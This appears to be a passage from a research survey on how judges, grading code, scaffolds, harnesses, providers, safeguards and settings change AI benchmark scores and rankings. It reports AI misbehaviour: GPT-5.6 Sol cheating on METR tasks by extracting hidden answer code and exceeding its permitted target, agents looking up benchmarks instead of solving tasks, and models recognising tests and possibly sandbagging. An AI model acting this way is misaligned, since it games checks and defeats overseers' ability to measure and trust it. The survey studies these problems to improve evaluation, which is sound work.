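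The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. FORTRESS and HarmBench test whether models give harmful help, and PERSUADE consists of student essays that the judge marks from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Alteration | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to flip the verdict | 50% | 63% | not run |
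| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Made longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Layout changed (range of three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Exact copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |

No judge was robust to every alteration on every benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both safety benchmarks and cost far less than the others, but it scored only 38% on exact copies in HarmBench. Layout changes hurt the judges' performance more than paraphrasing did on HarmBench and PERSUADE, but less on FORTRESS. The effect of layout matters because models format their replies differently.

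These figures are rough. Dev and colleagues used about ten items per benchmark because each alteration takes money and human time, so a single verdict can move a result by ten points. A language model wrote the altered replies, and some low scores may come from rewrites that didn't change the correct verdict as intended. A human reviewer accepted all the rewrites on these three benchmarks without editing them.

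A further test used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The software edited 16 transcripts to introduce violations and 16 to make them meet the criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose scores often contradicted its own reasoning. The first two columns below give the measured error rates. The last two give the failure rates that an evaluator would report with each judge, according to the formula, if the true rate were 5% or 50%.

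| Judge | Violations missed | False alarms | Reported if truth is 5% | Reported if truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 46.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.5% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.3% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 56.3% |

For a fairly safe agent with a true failure rate of 5%, switching the judge from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro would nearly triple the reported rate. Opus 4.5 comes closest to the true rate even though it misses the most violations, because its misses offset some of its false alarms. The judges' error rates were measured on few transcripts (a false-alarm rate of 6.3% is one transcript in 16), so the true ones could be quite different.

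### Faults in scoring code

A program grades more consistently than an LLM judge, but a fault in it can affect thousands of replies in the same way. In BBQ, the bias test, the wording and position of the "unknown" option vary between questions. In a copy of the dataset published by Ai2, a research institute, the option is "Not known" in third place for one question and "Can't be determined" in first place for another. The version of BBQ in LM Evaluation Harness hard-codes the positions of the "unknown" answers. Zhao and colleagues report that when it was run on a dataset with a different arrangement, it misclassified over 8,000 answers without an error message. This kind of fault can make a model look more or less biased than it is.

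Another fault in the same harness gave LLaMA-3.1-8B nearly perfect marks on every summarisation task in LongBench, which tests models on long documents. A user found the fault by comparing the marks with published results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers test scoring code on cases where they know how the score should behave. For instance, adding a perfect summary should never lower a similarity score.

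In October 2026, Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applied this idea to τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The grader compares the final database with the one that a reference solution would leave, and checks that the agent told the customer certain things. Chen's audit includes three controls with known answers:

- An agent that does nothing must fail, and so must one that says the right things without changing the database.
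- The reference solution must pass.
- A reply that spells a required item in another accepted way must pass.

Five more checks concern the database. For example, grading a run must not alter the data, grading it twice must give the same verdict, and the order in which runs are graded must not affect the results.

Chen tested the checks by deliberately adding faults to the shop grader, the airline grader and a third grader written for the test. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that demonstrably changed a grader's behaviour, and raised no alarm on the repaired original. Only the do-nothing control caught graders that passed every run or ignored the database, and only the alternative-spelling control caught graders that were too strict about wording. In each of the three graders, the checks missed a fault that suppressed the grader's own error messages. Chen designed the faults, so the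 detection rate may be lower for faults nobody has thought of.

The audit also addresses a real fault. τ-bench's grader works out the expected result by resetting the database and running the reference solution, and it doesn't restore the database to the state the agent left. The grader's verdict is correct, and τ-bench's own software doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness read it after each session ended, so its database check compared the reference solution's result with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed.

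Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database and corrected the verdicts. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek's original lead was too small to be meaningful, but after the correction DeepSeek trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 16 points. The error rate again depended on the model, with the faulty setup passing about 94% of DeepSeek's failed runs and about 70% of Qwen3.8-Flash's. These errors came from how Chen's harness used the grader, so they don't cast doubt on scores from τ-bench's own software. Chen could not repeat the audit on a second agent benchmark because an outside harness could not reconstruct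 the correct final state there.

### Tests that reject correct code

Program tests can also check for the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The harness then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The fix has to pass them all.

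Developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can require things that the description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers, that found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix without that function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. One such problem describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

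OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct code cause failures, so flawed problems are probably more common in this group than in the benchmark as a whole. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500, and the audit gives no figure for the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because a model tends to pass consistently when an incomplete fix is enough, and OpenAI left out the problems that o3 passed consistently.

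OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. Engineers reviewed 286 problems flagged by an automated screen of model attempts and tests, and judged 249 of the 731 public problems to be broken. They named overly lenient grading as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

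Overly strict tests favour models that have seen the original repair in their training data, because these models can pass a flawed test that equally skilled models would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version.

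### What to do about cheating

Sometimes a model passes a test by breaking the rules, and the evaluator has to decide how to grade the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent harness.

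| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

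The three rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeds within the rules, which may understate its ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures whether the model can pass the tests by any means. Discarding the attempts would be fair if models cheated at random, but they may well cheat more on tasks they find hard.

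These rules all depend on detecting the cheating, which is itself a grading problem and subject to error. Under the standard rule, an exploit that METR misses counts as a success and raises the time horizon. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

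## What surrounds the model: tools, budgets, serving and safeguards

Testing a chatbot takes little more than a prompt, a model and a grader. But an agent works in many steps, and between steps other software controls what the model sees, what it can do and whether it continues. The service that hosts the model and any safety filters also affect the outcome. All of this is part of the configuration *c*, which developers often don't describe when they publish a score.

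### What a scaffold adds

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task description, a list of tools and standing instructions. The model replies with an action, such as a request to open a file. The scaffold finds the action in the reply, carries it out and adds the result to the prompt for the model's next reply. This repeats until the model submits a fix or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

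Small details of this loop can decide whether the agent passes. If the model makes a typing error in a tool call, one scaffold reports the error so the model can try again, while another ends the run. When the history gets too long for the *context window* (the text the model can take in at once), one scaffold deletes the oldest messages and another replaces them with a summary. Some scaffolds also test a repair before accepting it.

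Retries alone can have a large effect. Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the scaffold allows three attempts and can detect a successful one, the success rate is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If it can't, and submits one of the three at random, the rate stays at 40%.

Extra tools don't always help an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent at the web company Vercel that went from 80% to 100% on its tasks after engineers cut its tools from 15 to two. A tool can also change what a task measures. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of their agent tests and found agents that had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

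On SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python repairs discussed above, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Of all the choices in setting up an agent benchmark, Epoch AI thinks the scaffold matters most, especially for weaker models.

An agent's score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. SWE-bench has a leaderboard for whole systems and a separate comparison in which every model uses the same minimal agent. Even scores from one organisation can be hard to compare over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so a newer model's higher score may be partly due to the upgrade.

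Comparisons that hold the scaffold fixed have been rare. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks. They found that earlier researchers had used the same scaffold for four or more of those models on only two of the benchmarks. Developers' announcements often mix setups. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found this in the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in early September. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reports 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reports 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but someone who took its score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would put Sol almost 20 points ahead.

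### Memory and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent must work out. The score compares the agent's efficiency, measured in actions, with that of human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

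The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to choose what to record in the notes that the harness carries forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

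| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

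With the Provider Adapter, Astra scores at least 96.7% at every effort setting. With the Standard harness, its score depends heavily on effort.

The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other developers' models under identical, minimal conditions, while the 99.9% score shows how well it performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It now reports both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the two harnesses.

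OpenAI had objected to the generic harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported the same conclusion.

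Having two harnesses makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW's launch coverage did so too. The gap between those numbers splits in the same way as the gap between two developers' scores in the first section:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

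Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points under the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points come from giving Astra a different harness.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

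### Tokens, steps, time and money

An agent has to stop when its budget runs out. An agent that needs 60 steps to finish a task will always fail under a limit of 50, even if every step is correct. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their logs, where agents with a bare scaffold often reached a plausible repair and then ran out of steps.

A small step budget can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an agent has an independent 2% chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step. The chance of at least one such action is 18% in a run of 10 steps (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% in a run of 50. A test that stops after 10 steps would miss most of the risk in a 50-step task.

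A larger reasoning budget doesn't reliably raise a score, so an evaluator who tests one setting can't safely assume that a higher one would do at least as well. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 agent attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. The higher setting reduced accuracy in most runs. These are 2025 models, and more effort usually helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but under the Standard harness even Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort.

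Kapoor and colleagues also recorded what each agent cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price. A buyer with a fixed budget might therefore get more from o4-mini, even though GPT-5 ranks higher on accuracy. *SWE-Effi* (2025) similarly re-scores combinations of models and scaffolds on SWE-bench under limited resources.

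Reducing a model's reasoning effort doesn't always make a run cheaper. With the Standard harness, Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning as at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that plans less takes more actions. A more elaborate scaffold can lower or raise the cost, depending on the model. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 cost $34 with the simplest scaffold and $23 with the most elaborate one, which also solved more tasks. For GLM-5.1, the elaborate scaffold raised the cost from about $13 to $21.

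### The claim that the harness outweighs the model

In their position paper of May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness, by which they mean roughly what is here called the scaffold, is often a stronger influence on an agent's performance than the model. They limit the claim to long tasks and to models of similar ability. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M under harness H. They define

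HV(M) = Var over H of B(M, H)
MV(H) = Var over M of B(M, H)

HV measures how much one model's score varies between harnesses, and MV measures how much scores vary between models under one harness. The claim is that HV is often as large as MV or larger. If so, attributing every leaderboard score to the model alone is often a mistake, because the harness also affects the scores.

In their theoretical argument, Zhang and colleagues treat an agent as a feedback system with the harness as its controller. The model receives only what the harness puts in the prompt, retains only what the harness carries forward, and can correct a mistake only if the harness returns the result. They conclude that recovering from errors and keeping track of a long task are properties of the harness that a better model cannot supply.

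Astra's results, published four months later, suggest that conclusion was too strong. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.9 points more than Sol, partly because it wrote notes that ARC Prize found unusually precise and dense. This doesn't refute the narrower claim about models of similar ability, since Astra and Sol differ greatly in ability. But it suggests that a better model can manage more of its own memory, at least when the harness gives it somewhere to write.

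On the public SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under a common scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 45.9%, and scored 55.4% when it ran in Anthropic's product Claude Code. Different teams built these scaffolds with different amounts of engineering, so the comparison can't show which component raised the score.

Zhang and colleagues also cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. When a general-purpose scaffold replaced one designed for repairing code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both scores fell by 34 points, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points under either scaffold. A large harness effect makes a ranking unreliable only if the effect differs between models, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

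Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by running three models under three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole history and did not try to recover from failed tool calls. The improved one summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full one added self-checks, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state.

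| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Gap between best and worst | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

The average HV is 7.8 times the average MV. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance in the nine scores, the model for about 3%, and their interaction for the remaining 9% or so.

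The choice of models and harnesses partly explains this ratio. The researchers picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which keeps MV small, and compared a deliberately bare harness with a full one, which makes HV large. They don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they acknowledge that HV depends on which harnesses an evaluator samples and that harnesses also affect the leaderboard they used to find similar models.

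The experiment is a weak test of the claim about long tasks, because 91 of the 100 problems would take a person an hour or less. It is also small. Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals among nine possible comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt in 200. They also propose that a harness affects reliability through three properties, but they didn't measure any of them in this experiment.

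In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on a different kind of task, with the model mattering more than the harness. Five models each had to improve another agent's harness, working either in a shared coding harness or in one made by their own developer. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved on hidden test cases. Changing the model moved this share by 0.142 on average, about 1.8 times the 0.079 from changing the coding harness.

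Developers' own harnesses had no consistent advantage in this experiment, doing better than the shared one in 9 of 20 comparisons, although both GPT models did much better in OpenAI's Codex on one task. Unlike the three models in the earlier experiment, these five differed widely in ability, and both coding harnesses in each comparison were finished products. The two studies are therefore compatible, because whether the model or the harness matters more depends on how much the models differ and how much the harnesses differ. For the same reason, neither ratio shows how much of another benchmark's score comes from the model.

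### Who serves the model

Evaluators often reach a model through a hosting company, or *provider*, and several providers may offer the same open model. Epoch AI ran open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else constant. Every model's score differed between providers, some more than others. The newer GLM-4.6 fared noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3.

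Many of the causes were unrelated to scientific knowledge. Some providers rejected requests that exceeded a rate limit, returned empty replies, or cut replies off below the advertised length limit. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting when reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Under this rule, a model that would answer 80% of the questions correctly scores 40% through a provider that fails on half of them even after retries. The rule is reasonable for judging a provider's reliability but misleading for judging a model. On its public benchmarking site, Epoch AI resolves such errors before reporting a score, except in extreme cases.

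The interface used to access a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model's score on τ-bench differed by 23 points between its own interface and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reports that using its newer interface improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

An evaluator who repeats a test a month later under the same model name may be testing a different system. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that OpenRouter could by default serve versions that differ in *quantization*, the numerical precision at which the weights are stored.

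### Safeguards on or off

Developers often surround a model with safeguards, such as a classifier that screens requests and replies and blocks the ones it flags as dangerous. A test measures the model as its developer trained it only if these classifiers are switched off; otherwise it measures the product that customers use.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a model without its classifier, and the model gives harmful help in 30 cases. With the classifier on, the classifier blocks 27 of those replies, so the product's failure rate is 3%. That rate matters to an ordinary customer, while the 30% rate matters to a developer working out how much the product's safety depends on the classifier, or to anyone who might run the model without it.

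A model's failure rate with a classifier in place can't be calculated from its failure rate without one, so the evaluator has to test the two together. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful replies in its own tests may catch far fewer of this model's, because a disguised request that gets the model to help may also get past the classifier. The test should also include harmless requests, since a classifier that blocks everything would have a failure rate of zero on the harmful ones.

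Safeguards can hide a dangerous ability that an evaluator wants to measure. If a filter blocks every request in a hacking test, the product scores zero, however skilled the model is.

Comparisons between models need the same safeguard setting for each model. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The company says that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That sentence gives the setting only for Sol. If Astra's safeguards were on, some of the difference could come from them rather than from the models.

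### How a model can recognise a test

An agent's surroundings can also reveal that it is being tested. It might find an email account with only four messages, a company whose files all concern the task, or a payment tool that confirms every purchase instantly. Prompts give clues too. One business task in the GDPval benchmark requires a spreadsheet, and its prompt includes the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took that sentence as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task to be practical work, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too.

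These judgements come from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The dataset had 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

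Li and colleagues summarise each model's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

The measurement itself depends on its setup. Questions that work well for one model can work poorly for another, so the researchers selected a separate set for each model, which raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over a fixed set. Which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, and all the judges tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use. Agents' work makes up 44% of the real transcripts and 24% of the test ones, so a model may have gained some accuracy from the type of task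 alone.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming that the models answer honestly, which the study did not test. They also cite evidence that models do notice tests. Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of certain test runs, and in other experiments researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to this awareness.

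A model that recognizes a test can bias a safety result in either direction. It may behave well because it expects a grade, or badly because it believes that nobody in a simulation can be hurt. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose, or use its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat.

A simple model shows why the direction matters. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Let *p*ₜ be its rate of unsafe behaviour in those runs, and *p*ᵤ its rate in the others. If the model behaves in real use as it does when it doesn't suspect a test, then

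observed rate − real rate = r(pₜ − pᵤ)

Suppose the model recognises 80% of the runs as tests and its real rate of unsafe behaviour is 10%. If recognition lowers the rate to 2%, the evaluator observes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%, and the model looks safer than it is. If recognition raises the rate to 20%, the evaluator observes 18%. EvalDetectBench helps estimate *r*, or at least an upper limit on it, but it doesn't measure the difference between *p*ₜ and *p*ᵤ. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to trust a safety result less, but not a basis for adjusting it up or down.

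## How far an evaluator's choices can reverse a ranking

Many readers of safety scores want to know which of two models is safer. As with scaffolds, a change of settings can reverse the order only if it affects the two models differently. To find out how often the order reverses, an evaluator has to run several models through many configurations and compare them in each one.

### Three models in 48 configurations

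Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5. They used TruthfulQA, BBQ and XSTest, along with CrowS-Pairs, another test of social bias, and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises implicit hate speech. They varied four settings:

- **Template:** a bare question, a version that first tells the model to be careful and honest, a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to think step by step.
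- **Decoding:** greedy, or sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7, averaged over five runs.
- **Worked examples:** none, three or five.
- **Scoring:** log-probability scoring, or a search pattern that extracts the answer from a written reply.

Written replies work with every combination of the other settings, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12. CrowS-Pairs can use only those 12, while the other benchmarks use all 48. The three models have 612 scores in total. Every configuration of a benchmark used the same 292 or 295 questions, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the differences between its scores.

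The researchers tried to choose settings that evaluators would plausibly use. Most come from the benchmarks' own papers, the defaults of common harnesses or earlier research on prompts. The step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7 have weaker support, so the researchers also report results without them. They fixed the list of settings and the measure of reversal in advance, so they could not add a setting just because it reversed a ranking.

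Even a few plain configurations disagreed. The table shows how the models ranked on TruthfulQA with greedy decoding and no worked examples.

| Template | Scoring | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Written reply | Yi | Mistral | Qwen |
| Bare question | Log-probability | Mistral | Qwen | Yi |
| Detailed instruction | Written reply | Qwen | Yi | Mistral |
| Detailed instruction | Log-probability | Mistral | Qwen | Yi |

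Each model comes first at least once. The orders were the same in three random samples of 80% of the questions, except that Qwen and Yi tied in one sample. This is a weak check, because samples that large share most of their questions.

### The reversal rate

For two models A and B, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B does, and |C| the total number of configurations. Then

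reversal rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

The rate is 0 if the two models never change order, and it can't exceed 0.5. For the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations go against the majority, so the rate is 23/48, or 0.479. An evaluator who picked one configuration at random would get the minority result almost half the time. If the other 25 configurations all favour the other model, two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree in 2 × 25 × 23 / (48 × 47), or 51%, of cases.

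The next table gives the rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark. The number in brackets is how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | All settings | Without step-by-step template and temperature 0.7 | Written replies only | Log-probability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.407 (4) | 0.361 (4) | 0.000 (1) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.407 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
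| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.444 (4) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.333 (5) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | 0.000 (2) | not possible | 0.250 (3) |

On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, an evaluator could produce all six orderings of the three models, though one appears only at a temperature of 0.7. Dropping the two less standard settings lowers the reversal rate on TruthfulQA and BBQ but raises it on ToxiGen and XSTest, because many of the configurations discarded there agreed with the majority.

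Keeping to one scoring rule reduces reversals more on some benchmarks than on others. All 12 configurations of TruthfulQA that score by log-probability rank the models in the same order. Scoring by log-probability and scoring written replies test different things, so part of the reversal on TruthfulQA and BBQ comes from treating two tests as one. This mixing can't explain the reversals on ToxiGen and XSTest, where the rate is no lower when only written replies are scored.

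The reversal rate does not account for the size of a lead. A lead of one question in 295 counts as much as a lead of 30 points, so some reversals may be noise. The count of orderings is also slightly inflated, because the researchers break ties alphabetically. On CrowS-Pairs, with the less standard settings excluded, a tie produces a second ordering even though no pair of models reverses.

Kendall's rank correlation, like Spearman's, ranges from −1 to 1. Between pairs of configurations, it averaged 0.05 on TruthfulQA, 0.13 to 0.16 on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, and 0.63 on CrowS-Pairs. On the first four benchmarks, the ranking under one configuration was a very poor predictor of the ranking under another.

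Faults in a harness can change results as much as its settings do. Li, Fan and Zhuang found eight faults in their own code and reran the whole grid. The most serious one cut off the end of long prompts, so when worked examples made a prompt too long, the model never received the question. Scores changed by as much as 51 points between the two versions.

The grid also used models compressed to four-bit weights, which fit on a consumer graphics card. The researchers repeated 18 comparisons of the three models at 16-bit precision, and the order stayed the same in 17. Those comparisons used only the plainest settings, so they don't show whether compression affects the rest of the grid.

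### Pass or fail

Some decisions depend on a threshold instead of a ranking. A buyer might require a score of at least 50% on TruthfulQA, for example. The *compliance flip rate* is the chance that two different configurations, picked at random, disagree about whether a model passes. If the model passes in a share p of n configurations,

compliance flip rate = 2n / (n − 1) × p × (1 − p)

Qwen reaches 50% on TruthfulQA in 36 of 48 configurations, so p is 0.75 and the rate is 96/47 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.38. Counting pairs gives the same result, since 36 × 12 = 432 of the 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs of configurations combine a pass with a fail.

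The flip rate depends heavily on the threshold. Mistral's scores on TruthfulQA range from 37.3% to 69.5%. A threshold of 50% splits its 48 configurations evenly and gives a flip rate of 51%, the highest possible for that number of configurations. With a threshold of 70%, Mistral fails every time and the flip rate is zero, although its scores are the same. On BBQ, the 70% threshold gives Qwen a flip rate of 49.6%. The researchers chose both thresholds as illustrations after seeing the results, so these rates may not be typical.

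### One nominal setup in three packages

Even evaluators who agree on the settings can get very different scores. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran Qwen-2.5 through LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and Inspect, an evaluation package from the UK AI Security Institute. In each, they specified 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, no worked examples and 300 questions.

| Benchmark | LM Evaluation Harness | HELM | Inspect | Spread |
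|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not included in this release | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

The researchers don't attribute these spreads to the package alone, because the three packages run different tests. On TruthfulQA, LM Evaluation Harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, and Inspect compares the probabilities of the option letters. HELM joins texts before ranking them. The prompts and chat formatting also differ, and separating these influences would require changing the task definitions inside each package.

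Each package also drew its own 300 questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 46.0% and 67.7%. If the questions were independent random draws, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. A published list of settings is therefore not enough to reproduce a score unless it also names the package and its version.

### Choosing after the scores are in

An evaluator who chooses a configuration before seeing any scores may favour one model by accident, but not systematically. Bias arises when someone decides what to publish after seeing the scores.

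Suppose model B beats model A in 23 of 48 configurations and A beats B in the other 25. B's developer tries three configurations at random. The chance that B leads in at least one of them is

1 − (25/48 × 24/47 × 23/46) = 87%

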